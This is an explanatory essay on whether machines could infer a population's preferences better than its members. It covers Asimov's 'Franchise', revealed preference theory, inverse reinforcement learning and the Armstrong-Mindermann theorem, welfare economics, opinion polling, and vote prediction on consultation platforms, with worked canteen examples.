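# Could a machine know what a population wants better than its members do?

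## What it could mean to know a population's wants

Governments, companies and researchers have long tried to find out what large groups of people want by holding votes, running opinion polls and studying what people buy. Computer programs can now use a person's past choices and answers to estimate preferences the person has never expressed, which researchers call preference inference. A program can add up these estimates to describe what a town or a whole country wants. If the estimates became good enough, a machine might in some sense know what a population wants better than its members do. "Know" here means only that the machine's estimates are reliably correct.

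### "Franchise" and data democracy

The idea appeared in fiction before the technology existed. Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise", published in the magazine *If* in August 1955, is set in a United States where a computer called Multivac settles elections. In the story, people impatient for results had first built machines that compared a few early votes with past votes from the same places. Multivac needs only one voter, and in 2008 it selects Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, because he is the "most representative" American that year.

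On the TeachPrivacy blog, the legal scholar Daniel Solove quotes passages from the story that explain why one person could be enough. All Americans live under the same social pressures, so a close reading of one mind allows an estimate of the others. Multivac already has most of the relevant information before Norman arrives, and lacks only "certain imponderable attitudes of mind". Norman answers questions for three hours and afterwards remembers just one, about the price of eggs, according to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*. He never votes for a candidate, yet the story closes by declaring that the nation has, through him, exercised its "free, untrammeled franchise".

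Asimov's "Franchise" exaggerates real election forecasting. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, trace the story to the pollster George Gallup's successful prediction of Franklin Roosevelt's victory in 1936 and the UNIVAC I computer's successful prediction of Dwight Eisenhower's landslide in 1952. Polling rests on what they call the microcosm hypothesis, that the opinions in a random sample match those of the whole population within a margin of error. A sample of one, as in "Franchise", has an enormous margin of error, so Multivac must rely almost entirely on the data and model it already has.

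The British lawyer Jamie Susskind went further in his book *Future Politics* (2018), proposing what he calls data democracy. According to Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*, a central system would collect data from people's daily lives, such as their travel, purchases, searches, social media activity and even metabolic rates, and combine them into a detailed, constantly updated picture of what citizens want. This picture could supplement or replace voting. Susskind has reservations, including John Stuart Mill's point that taking part in politics develops people's faculties, according to a review of the book in E-International Relations.

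In the Berggruen Institute's *Digital Technology and Government*, Susskind also discusses a related scheme, which he credits to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. AI systems would vote on a citizen's behalf hundreds or thousands of times a day, using values the citizen had told them and data about the citizen's life. Susskind thinks one could convincingly argue that this is more democratic than ticking a box every few years, though he does not say it would be desirable. The scheme needs every citizen to state some values and authorise the systems to vote for them, whereas Multivac questions one person and data democracy questions nobody.

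### Kinds of preference

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. It is a mental state that nobody can measure directly, as *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) points out. Researchers therefore infer it from outward signs.

Suppose a staff canteen sells burgers and vegetable soup at the same price. Ruth, one of its 100 regular customers, has bought the burger on 18 of the last 20 working days. An analyst with the till records would infer that she prefers the burger. This is a revealed preference, one that an observer infers from a person's choices. The inference can be wrong. If the soup usually runs out before Ruth gets to the counter, her purchases are weak evidence of which she prefers.

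A stated preference is one a person reports when asked. On a questionnaire from the company's health officer, Ruth ticks soup. She may mean it, or she may want to make a good impression. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* lists several reasons for misreporting, including social image, fear of punishment and the hope of steering a collective decision. It also notes that some people are unaware of a preference until someone asks, so asking helps form the preference. In such a case, no preference exists beforehand for a machine to find.

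A reflective preference is the one a person holds, or would hold, after informed and careful thought. Suppose Ruth's doctor explains what the burgers do to her cholesterol. She spends a week weighing the risk against how much she enjoys them, and still ranks the burger first. Her reflective preference then agrees with her purchases and conflicts with her questionnaire answers. Another customer's reflective preference could easily agree with the questionnaire answers and conflict with the purchases.

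Now the canteen has to drop one of the two dishes. The manager needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice, and settles on a simple majority. The result is an aggregate preference. If 64 of the 100 customers usually buy the burger but 59 tick soup on the questionnaire, the majority rule selects the burger from the till records and soup from the questionnaires, and both counts are correct. An aggregate preference always depends on the kind of preference that goes in and on the rule that combines them. Revel and Pénigaud argue similarly that people can form reasonable representations of a nation's collective will, but that no such will exists independently of some procedure for finding it.

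### Four claims about what a machine knows

The claim that a machine knows what a population wants could mean any of the following:

- The counting claim: the machine knows how many members of the population want something.
- The individual claim: the machine knows what each member wants better than that member does.
- The reflection claim: the machine knows what members would want if they were informed and had thought carefully.
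- The welfare claim: the machine knows what is good for the members.

Writers on the subject often move between these claims without saying so. In Lechterman's account of data democracy, the data show what citizens want. Thwaite (2019), in *Literature Review on Elections, Political Campaigning and Democracy*, summarizes the same proposal by saying that the data could determine whether policies would benefit people. The first description combines the counting claim with revealed preferences, while the second is a welfare claim and needs different evidence.

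The counting claim is the easiest to check. Researchers can compare the machine's estimate with a full vote, or with a large random survey that the machine has not had access to. This checks only totals, and a machine can get totals right while getting many people wrong. Suppose that 59 of the canteen's 100 customers prefer soup. One program misclassifies 20 customers, ten in each direction, so it is right about 80 percent of individuals and its total is exactly 59. A second program misclassifies only ten soup-lovers and nobody else. It is right about 90 percent of individuals, but it reports 49 votes for soup, and the canteen wrongly drops soup. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for online deliberation platforms, where predicted votes can distort the overall pattern of support,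 and proposes testing that pattern separately.

A fair test of the individual claim needs a later event that Ruth and the machine can both try to predict. If the test were agreement with what Ruth says she wants, she would score perfectly by definition and the machine could at best tie. Instead, each Monday both could write down what she will buy on Friday, or how satisfied she will be after eating it. If the machine came closer over many weeks, it would be the better forecaster, which is possible because self-knowledge has limits. But even if it predicted every purchase, it would only be predicting her behaviour, and could still be wrong about what she wants. Lechterman observes that binge-watching, impulse-buying and trolling may reflect people's vices more than what they value.

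The individual claim also covers every member, so good average accuracy is not enough to establish it. In one set of results in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), predictions of political preferences were systematically more accurate for participants who described themselves as younger, liberal and college-educated. A machine with that pattern of errors might know some citizens' wants well and others' badly.

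The reflection claim is about what people would want after careful thought, but most customers will not spend a week thinking about lunch, and most citizens will not study a tax bill. The closest thing to a direct test is to give a random sample of people information and time to argue, and to record their views before and after. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to do this. If a machine correctly predicted the "after" results, that would be some evidence for the claim. The evidence would still be indirect because, as Revel and Pénigaud stress, such a poll records the considered judgment of a hypothetical public that is better informed than the actual one.

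The welfare claim is about what is good for people rather than what they prefer. Ruth's doctor may think that the soup is better for her even though she knows the risks and still prefers the burger. Data on health, income or life satisfaction can help show whether the doctor is right, but they cannot settle it, because someone must also judge how much a pleasant lunch counts against a longer life. People also want things for reasons other than their own good. A parent may prefer, on full reflection, to give up a career for a child. Lechterman adds the case of people who, even after due reflection, want to dominate others or sabotage their own wellbeing. Some philosophers hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what she would want if fully informed. On that view the reflection claim and the welfare claim are nearly the same, but the view itself needs a philosophical argument, which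 accurate prediction cannot supply.

### How well people know what others want

The counting claim is more modest than it sounds. It compares the machine with members of the population on a question they are badly placed to answer. Ruth knows her own lunch habits and those of a few colleagues, but she has no random sample of the people who eat in the canteen, let alone of the country.

Climate change provides a well-measured example. For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed 129,902 people in 125 countries, about 1,000 in most of them. They drew each national sample at random from residents aged 15 and over. Interviewers spoke to people by telephone in high-income countries and in person in low-income ones. Together the samples represent 92 percent of the world's population, according to the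 University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey* page.

In the survey, 69 percent of people said they would be willing to contribute 1 percent of their income to fighting climate change. Support was higher for things that cost the respondent nothing directly, with 86 percent endorsing social norms in favour of climate action and 89 percent wanting more political action. The survey also asked people to estimate what share of others in their own country would be willing to give the 1 percent. Our World in Data reports that the average estimate across countries was 43 percent, and that people guessed too low in every country.

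That is a gap of 26 percentage points. Plain ignorance does not explain it, because respondents with no idea could have answered 50 percent and come closer. Andre and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that people systematically misjudge what others think. It has practical consequences, because earlier research shows that many people contribute more to a common cause when they believe others are contributing.

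The 69 percent is a stated preference, and some of those people might not pay if a bill arrived. That does not make the guesses any more accurate, because respondents were estimating how others would answer the same question, not whether they would pay.

An ordinary survey does much better. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents and true support of 69 percent, sampling error is about three percentage points either way. Refusals and question wording add error, but they would have to add a great deal to match a miss of 26 points. It is also unlikely that most people guessed well and a few outliers pulled the average down. In a country with these average figures, half the respondents could have guessed within three points of the truth only if the other half guessed 20 percent or lower on average. On this question, a long-established survey method is more accurate than most members of the population.

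To support the counting claim, then, a machine should have to beat a survey, since beating the members proves little. A machine that falls short might still be useful where surveys are slow or expensive, or where nobody has asked the question. Some researchers hope to fill such gaps with synthetic respondents, which are language models prompted to answer as a person of a given description would. But success at counting is no evidence for the individual claim. The survey's respondents each answered only about themselves, and the researchers added up the answers. Almost nobody knew the total beforehand, but the survey gave the researchers no better knowledge of any respondent's mind than the respondent already had.

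### Knowing and deciding

None of the four claims, even if true, establishes who should decide. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in Spain, in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with artificial intelligence. Even if this figure was exactly right, no politician lost a seat because of it, and none should have, because a survey has no power to change a constitution. Similarly, when an opinion poll correctly predicts the winner on the eve of an election, the candidate takes office because of the votes, not the poll.

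In "Franchise", Multivac's prediction replaces the vote, and the story's irony depends on the reader noticing that predicting a vote is different from holding one. Multivac may well be right about what Americans would have chosen. Susskind's voting systems differ from it because each citizen would have given them a mandate. Any authority they had would come from that mandate, which a citizen could grant because the system was accurate and withdraw if it did badly.

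The more accurately a machine can estimate what people want, the more tempting it is to let the estimate decide for them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes this step as seemingly natural once digital twins, which are synthetic respondents each built from detailed data about one real person, represent people's political preferences accurately enough. Revel and Pénigaud want people to use machine-made pictures of collective opinion as compasses, which help a group see where it might go, and they warn against treating the output as a binding decision. What is at stake is partly self-determination, which means that a person or a people decides their own affairs. This is different from getting the outcome they want. If a canteen always served Ruth the lunch she would have picked, she would get that outcome without making the decision.

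## Inferring preferences from behaviour

Much of the data a machine could use to estimate preferences records behaviour, such as purchases, journeys and online clicks. Inferring preferences from this data requires a theory of how behaviour and preferences are connected. Economists developed such a theory for shopping, and computer scientists have developed related methods for longer sequences of actions. All of these approaches need some assumption about how well people's actions serve their preferences.

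### Consistent choices

The economist Paul Samuelson founded revealed preference theory in a 1938 article. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, which nobody can observe. Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and proposed starting from prices and purchases instead. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Under his consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, she never reveals the opposite preference on another occasion.

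Suppose the canteen changes its prices every month, and Ruth spends $36 on lunches in both March and April. Here are two possible records of what she buys:

| Record | Month | Burger | Soup | Ruth buys | Cost of the other month's lunches at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March | $4 | $2 | 7 burgers, 4 soups | $54 |
| A | April | $2 | $4 | 12 burgers, 3 soups | $30 |
| B | March | $4 | $2 | 7 burgers, 4 soups | $30 |
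| B | April | $2 | $4 | 4 burgers, 7 soups | $30 |

Record A passes. In April Ruth could have bought her March lunches for $30, so her choice reveals that she prefers the April ones. Her March purchases do not contradict this, because the April lunches would have cost $54 in March, more than she spent. Record B fails. Each month she turned down the other month's lunches although they were $6 cheaper, so her choices reveal both that she prefers the March lunches to the April ones and that she prefers the April lunches to the March ones.

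With more than two purchases, a shopper's choices can also form a longer cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to such cycles in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about finite records of prices and purchases, which *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains in its modern form. A record is consistent if it contains no cycle in which the shopper could have afforded the next bundle at every step and the next bundle was strictly cheaper at one or more steps. Afriat proved that a record is consistent exactly when it fits some utility function that rises with the quantity of goods, has no sudden jumps, and is concave, so that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. A record fits a utility function if, at each purchase, no affordable bundle had more utility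 than the one the shopper bought.

The theorem also provides a test that a computer can run quickly. For each purchase *t*, the computer looks for a number *u*ₜ, which stands for the utility of that bundle, and a positive number *λ*ₜ, which stands for the value of an extra dollar at the time. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, the numbers must satisfy

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of bundle *t* at the prices of *t*).

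Record A meets both conditions if March has a utility of 0, April has a utility of 6 and both *λ*s are 1. The conditions then become 6 ≤ 0 + 18 and 0 ≤ 6 − 6, which are both true. No numbers work for record B, because the March and April bundles would each need a lower utility than the other.

A consistent record shows that Ruth could have been maximizing some utility function, but usually not which one. In record A, an April utility of 12 satisfies the conditions as well as 6 does. Afriat's method turns each set of numbers into a complete utility function. With 6, Ruth prefers three burgers and seven soups to nine burgers and no soup, while with 12 she prefers the nine burgers. Both functions fit her purchases perfectly, and only further purchases at other prices could distinguish between them.

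A record can also pass because the test was easy. If prices never change and Ruth's budget grows, she cannot fail so long as she spends all of it. A record can fail only because the test assumes that people want more rather than less. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function fits every possible record, since someone indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

Inconsistent choices are also hard to interpret. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, recalls a well-known example in which a diner chooses chicken when the only alternative is steak tartare, but chooses the steak tartare when frog legs are also on the menu. This violates the weak axiom, yet it is sensible if the frog legs are a sign of a good kitchen, where raw meat is safer to order. The diner's preferences look inconsistent only if an analyst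 treats steak tartare in a good restaurant and in a doubtful one as the same thing.

People may also choose differently because they know someone is recording their choices. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) describes a woman who avoids her favourite political blog and picks another so that an observer won't learn her views. The paper assumes that she has a fixed ranking of the blogs and always prefers to reveal less about it. Even so, it proves that any pattern of choices is compatible with any ranking. The observer can learn about her ranking only by assuming more, for example that she subtracts a fixed penalty from a blog's value for each comparison that choosing it would reveal. This result is a reason for caution about inferring preferences from political choices made under observation, though it does not show that people commonly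 hide their preferences in this way.

### Noisy choices

Few people would pass a strict consistency test for long. Ruth bought the burger on 18 of 20 days at equal prices, and an exact theory has to treat the other two days as ties or errors. Random utility models allow for variation. They assume that the value of each option on a given day is a fixed part plus a random part, and that the person takes whichever option has the higher total. If the random parts follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, the result is the logit model:

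P(burger) = exp(*u*_burger) / [exp(*u*_burger) + exp(*u*_soup)]

Here *u* is the fixed part of an option's value and exp is the exponential function. Dividing the probability of a burger by the probability of soup gives the odds, which equal exp(*u*_burger − *u*_soup). Ruth's odds were 18 to 2, or 9, so the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

These units mean little on their own, because a person with strong preferences and a lot of randomness can produce the same odds as one with weak preferences and little randomness. A price change lets us convert them into dollars. Suppose the canteen takes a dollar off the soup, and over the next 20 days Ruth buys 15 burgers. Her odds are now 3 and the difference is about 1.1. The dollar halved her preference for the burger, so the original preference was worth about $2. The model predicts that with $2 off the soup she would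 buy each dish half the time, and with $3 off she would buy the burger on a quarter of days. But forty lunches are a small sample, and one burger fewer in the first period would raise the estimate to about $2.70.

The logit formula is convenient, and researchers also use it to pool comparisons from many people, but a preference can be recovered from noisy choices without it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study an experimenter who offers someone a growing number of randomly drawn pairs of options, then picks the ranking that disagrees least with the choices. They prove that under fairly mild conditions this estimate converges on the person's true preference, even if the experimenter does not know how often the person makes mistakes. The conditions include that the person is not indifferent between everything and that, whenever they prefer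 one option in a pair, they choose it more than half the time.

The condition about mistakes is the most worrying. It holds if errors are like slips of the hand. It fails if Ruth would rather have soup but buys the burger most days from habit. A longer record of her purchases then makes the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion that she prefers the burger.

### Goals behind a sequence of actions

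People often do things they do not want to do in order to get something they want. Suppose Omar leaves his desk at 11:45 each day, walks past a coffee bar, waits outside the canteen until it opens, and buys soup. He probably does not enjoy the wait. The simplest explanation is that he wants soup and knows it runs out early.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making this kind of inference by computer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns to act in ways that produce a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. The inferred function can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. If the canteen moved to another floor, a program that had copied Omar's route would go to the wrong place, while one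 that had inferred his goal could find the soup.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the main approaches. Early methods looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume noisy rationality, which applies the logit idea to whole courses of action, so that the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Other researchers have built in particular human failings, such as short-sighted planning.

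Some uncertainty about the reward always remains, but much of it is harmless or can be removed. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves a person's ranking of options unchanged. The observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different settings. Armstrong and Mindermann identified a worse problem, which arises when the person may be irrational in ways the observer does not know.

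### The Armstrong and Mindermann theorem

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the reward function *R* represents what a person wants, and the policy *π* is the rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action, which is the best evidence that behaviour could provide. The observer still has to work out *p* and *R* from *p*(*R*).

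For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, so a machine that predicted all of Ruth's purchases might still not know what she wants.

A machine that acts on a guess about people's preferences could serve them very badly. Regret is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result that for every policy, there is some reward function by which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. If the machine cannot rule out any reward function, even a cautious policy cannot protect against regret that large.

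Now suppose that Omar takes a second slice of cake at every office party. At least four explanations predict exactly the same behaviour:

| Planner | What Omar wants | How he acts | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | A second slice | He does what he most wants | Offering him more cake |
| Anti-rational | To avoid a second slice | He does what he least wants | Taking the cake away |
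| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | He takes a second slice regardless | Nothing |
| Weak-willed | To stop at one slice for his health, though he enjoys cake | He gives in when cake is in front of him | Putting the cake out of sight |

Let the reward *R* give Omar 1 point for taking the second slice and 0 for leaving it. A rational planner *p* picks the action with the most points, so he takes the slice. Under the reversed reward −*R*, taking the slice scores −1 and leaving it still scores 0. An anti-rational planner −*p* picks the action with the fewest points, so he takes the slice again. The indifferent planner takes the slice even when every action scores 0. Watching Omar at more parties would not show which explanation is right, since they all predict that he will take a second slice at the next party too.

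Most people would dismiss the anti-rational and indifferent explanations as absurd, but a computer can't rule them out using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must be enough to reproduce Omar's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. All three explanations are close to that minimum. The rational one adds only "and he wants whatever he does" to the description, the indifferent one adds only "and he wants nothing", and the anti-rational one needs two extra minus signs.

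The weak-willed explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how much Omar cares about his health, how much he enjoys cake, and how strongly the sight of cake affects him. Real biases involve many such details. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to include facts like these, so a simplicity rule would tend to rank the explanation that most people find plausible below the absurd ones.

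Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but present it only as a conjecture. Their result about minus signs does not depend on it. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true explanation gives another that is almost equally simple, so choosing the simplest explanation cannot even distinguish what Omar wants from its exact opposite. Program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would already have to know that explanation. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

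People infer each other's wishes from behaviour all the time, and often agree. If Omar asks the host to hide the cake after his first slice, most people would take this as strong evidence that he wants to stop at one. But the request would also fit a rational planner who likes both second slices and hidden cake. People reject that explanation because they assume that hardly anyone has such tastes. If Omar says he wishes he had stopped, an observer still has to assume that he means it, because speaking is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". People share many of them, so they can often judge each other's wishes correctly, but a machine that has only records of behaviour must get them from somewhere else.

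### How much has to be assumed

The theorem is about an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, but even a modest assumption can rule out many explanations. If the observer assumes that Omar chooses the better option more than half the time, the anti-rational explanation fails, and the convergence result of Chambers and colleagues shows that enough varied choices can then identify a preference. However, this assumption is false for the systematic mistakes that an observer would most like to detect.

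Later work has tried to learn the mistakes themselves. In a paper submitted to a 2019 machine learning conference, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method that starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. The method can also learn the planner from examples in which the reward is already known. If Omar were playing chess for a prize, an observer could reasonably assume that he wanted to win, treat his bad moves as errors, and learn something about how he plans. To use that knowledge to interpret his eating, the observer must also assume that he makes the same kinds of errors with cake as with chess.

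The process that produces a choice may also be evidence of what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, who calls a bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from her opponent's manner. But the engineer would still need to know what each part of the program represented, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

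### Deciding which choices to trust

Economists face a practical version of this problem when they assess whether a policy makes people better off. The traditional method relies on people's choices, and Thoma (2020) notes that part of its appeal is humility about what is in other people's interests. But it gives conflicting answers when choices change with details that seem irrelevant. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12.

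In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008, published in a journal in 2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that keeps choices as the standard. It defines a choice situation as a set of options and a set of "ancillary conditions", which are features that may affect what a person does but that a policymaker should ignore, such as the order of a list or when the person chooses. One option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if the person never picks the other when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. The method gives no ranking where choices conflict.

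Suppose Omar orders fruit when the host asks him the day before a party, but takes cake when both are on the table. He does not unambiguously choose either over the other. One might argue that the earlier choice is better because Omar is calm, or that the later one is better because only then can he appreciate the cake. Bernheim and Rangel say that the pattern of choices cannot settle which is better. Asking Omar which choice to respect would not settle it either, because his answer would be another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular mood.

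Under this method, a series of unambiguous improvements can never lead back to its starting point, however erratic a person's choices are, so any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any criterion that makes finer distinctions will sometimes overrule a choice the person actually makes. But the more a person's choices conflict, the fewer options the method can rank.

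To rank more options, an analyst can exclude suspect choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if evidence other than the choices themselves shows that the person misperceived the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out does not show that they wanted to be hit by a car. A suspect choice counts as a mistake if the person's choices in other situations contradict it. An analyst could exclude Omar's second slice if he was deep in conversation and did not notice taking it, but not if he knew what he was doing.

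This supplies the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed is necessary. Somebody must decide which conditions are irrelevant and which evidence shows that a person was confused. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that analysts may make these decisions differently, and consider it an advantage that their method shows where analysts disagree.

### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to a wider movement in economics, in which they include Bernheim and Rangel. Its method, which they call preference purification, is to treat a person's inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology provides no evidence of such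 an agent, and no explanation of how it would form its preferences.

They illustrate the objection with a man called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. If Joe's choices were due to faulty reasoning, SuperReasoner should choose the same food however it is displayed, and that choice would reveal what Joe really prefers. But SuperReasoner may know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake and still find that neither outweighs the other. He could then follow his inclination to take the more prominent one without making an error of reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference that an economist or a machine could discover.

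The philosopher Daniel Hausman offered the most developed defence of purification. He defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant, and holds that sound reasoning can show that some factors, such as the position of a dish, are irrelevant. Infante and colleagues reply that reasoning may still leave cake and fruit unranked, and that Hausman himself does not claim it must rank every pair of options. After he responded to their article, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

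The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel than against economists who claim to know people's true preferences. Bernheim had already explained in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that their criterion is to respect choices directly, without making any claim about the objectives behind them. Excluding some choices does not require assuming an inner rational agent either, since to exclude the pedestrian's choice, one needs to know only that he did not see the car. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. But Joe sees both dishes clearly, so Bernheim and Rangel's method gives no ranking of cake and fruit for him. The objection applies in full to an economist who goes beyond the method to rank them.

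*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in a different way. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. It argues that purification can rely on structural rationality and so doesn't need a perfect reasoner inside the person. This answers the complaint about bad psychology, but there will often be several ways to make a person's attitudes fit together. A student with coherent attitudes would value the coffee mug equally whether she was selling it or choosing it, but that value could be either $3.12 or $7.12.

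## Inferring preferences from stated views

Asking people what they want involves less guesswork than inferring it from their purchases, though a researcher still has to assume that respondents mean what they say. The main difficulty is that nobody can ask everyone about everything. Pollsters question a tiny part of the population, and participants in an online consultation vote on a small share of the proposals, so someone has to estimate the missing answers. Language models can now also produce answers to questions that nobody has been asked.

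### Sampling and reweighting

An opinion poll begins with a random draw. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, selects home addresses at random and invites people who live there to join a panel, which it surveys repeatedly. For a share *p* and *n* respondents, the margin of error from chance alone, at the usual 95 percent level, is about

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

The size of the population hardly matters, so a few thousand people can be enough for a country.

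In practice most people do not take part. For one survey in June 2026, Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 of the 4,069 selected panel members answered, or 86 percent. The response rate falls to 3 percent when Pew also counts the people who had refused to join the panel or had since left it. The formula gives a margin of error of at most 1.7 points for a sample of this size, but Pew reports 1.8 because correcting the sample makes the estimates slightly less precise. Neither margin covers the possibility that the people who take part differ from those who don't.

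Pollsters reduce that risk by reweighting. Suppose a town polls its residents about a new tram line. Graduates make up 40 percent of the adults but 60 percent of the respondents. Among respondents, 70 percent of graduates and 40 percent of the others support the tram, so the raw result is 58 percent. The pollster gives each graduate a weight of 40/60, or about 0.67, and everyone else a weight of 60/40, or 1.5. This lowers estimated support to 52 percent. In practice, pollsters adjust for many characteristics at once.

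Reweighting corrects only for the characteristics a pollster includes. According to Pew Research Center, some polls before the 2016 American election had too many highly educated voters, who tended to favour Hillary Clinton, and did not adjust for it. The method also assumes that people who answer resemble people of the same type who don't. If the town's non-graduates who ignored the poll like the tram less than the non-graduates who answered, 52 percent is too high, and weighting by education can't correct it.

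Polls nevertheless do well where researchers can check them. Pew Research Center compared polls with high-response government surveys on more than 20 topics, such as employment, vaccination and military service, and found that national polls like its own came within a few percentage points on average. These topics are facts about people's lives, however, and no government office keeps a true count of opinions to compare polls against. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns that bots and people who answer only for the money are getting into cheaper polls that let people sign themselves up, which particularly affects estimates for young and Hispanic adults.

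### Filling in missing votes

Consultation platforms such as Polis and Remesh let participants write propositions and vote on those that others have written. Taiwan used Polis to shape its rules for Uber, and the United Nations has used Remesh in peace-building, according to Lequeu and colleagues. A large consultation has far more propositions than anyone can read. The result is a matrix with a row for each participant, a column for each proposition, and a great many blanks. If the canteen ran such a consultation, part of its matrix might look like this, with +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement:

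| | Meat-free Mondays | No disposable cups | Open half an hour earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −1 | blank | +1 |
| Omar | blank | +1 | +1 |
| Priya | +1 | +1 | blank |

Polis fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes on that proposition, then looks for groups of participants who vote alike. This leaves every proposition's average unchanged, but it makes participants who voted on very few propositions look average. Remesh instead fills in missing votes using both patterns in the votes and a language model's representation of what each proposition means.

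A common technique for predicting individual votes is factorization. Each participant *i* gets a short list of numbers *u*ᵢ, and each proposition *j* gets a list *t*ⱼ of the same length. A program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to get *u*ᵢ · *t*ⱼ, and converts the total into a probability:

P(participant *i* agrees with proposition *j*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*u*ᵢ · *t*ⱼ)]

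This is the logit formula again, with the total in place of a difference in value. The program starts with random numbers, compares the resulting probabilities with the votes it has, adjusts the numbers to improve the fit, and repeats. Suppose Ruth ends up with (−1, 1), Omar with (2, 0.5) and meat-free Mondays with (1, −1). Ruth's total is −2, which gives a 12 percent chance of agreement and is consistent with her vote against the idea. Omar's total is 1.5, which gives 82 percent, so the program fills his blank with +1.

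A newly submitted proposition has few votes to learn from, so a variant called STUMP calculates *t*ⱼ from the proposition's wording. A language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, and the program learns to convert that list into a short one that predicts votes.

### Accurate votes and a distorted picture

Suppose that 50 office workers and 50 warehouse workers take part in the canteen's consultation, and a program predicts all their votes on four propositions:

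| Proposition | Office workers who agree | Warehouse workers who agree | Predicted, office | Predicted, warehouse | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat-free Mondays | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| No disposable cups | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Better ingredients at higher prices | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Open half an hour earlier | 40 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The program gets 350 of the 400 votes right, or 87.5 percent. It does so by extending the split between office and warehouse to the opening hours, although 80 percent of each group want the canteen to open earlier. The predicted matrix shows 50 percent support overall and none in the warehouse, so the one thing the staff agree on looks like another dispute.

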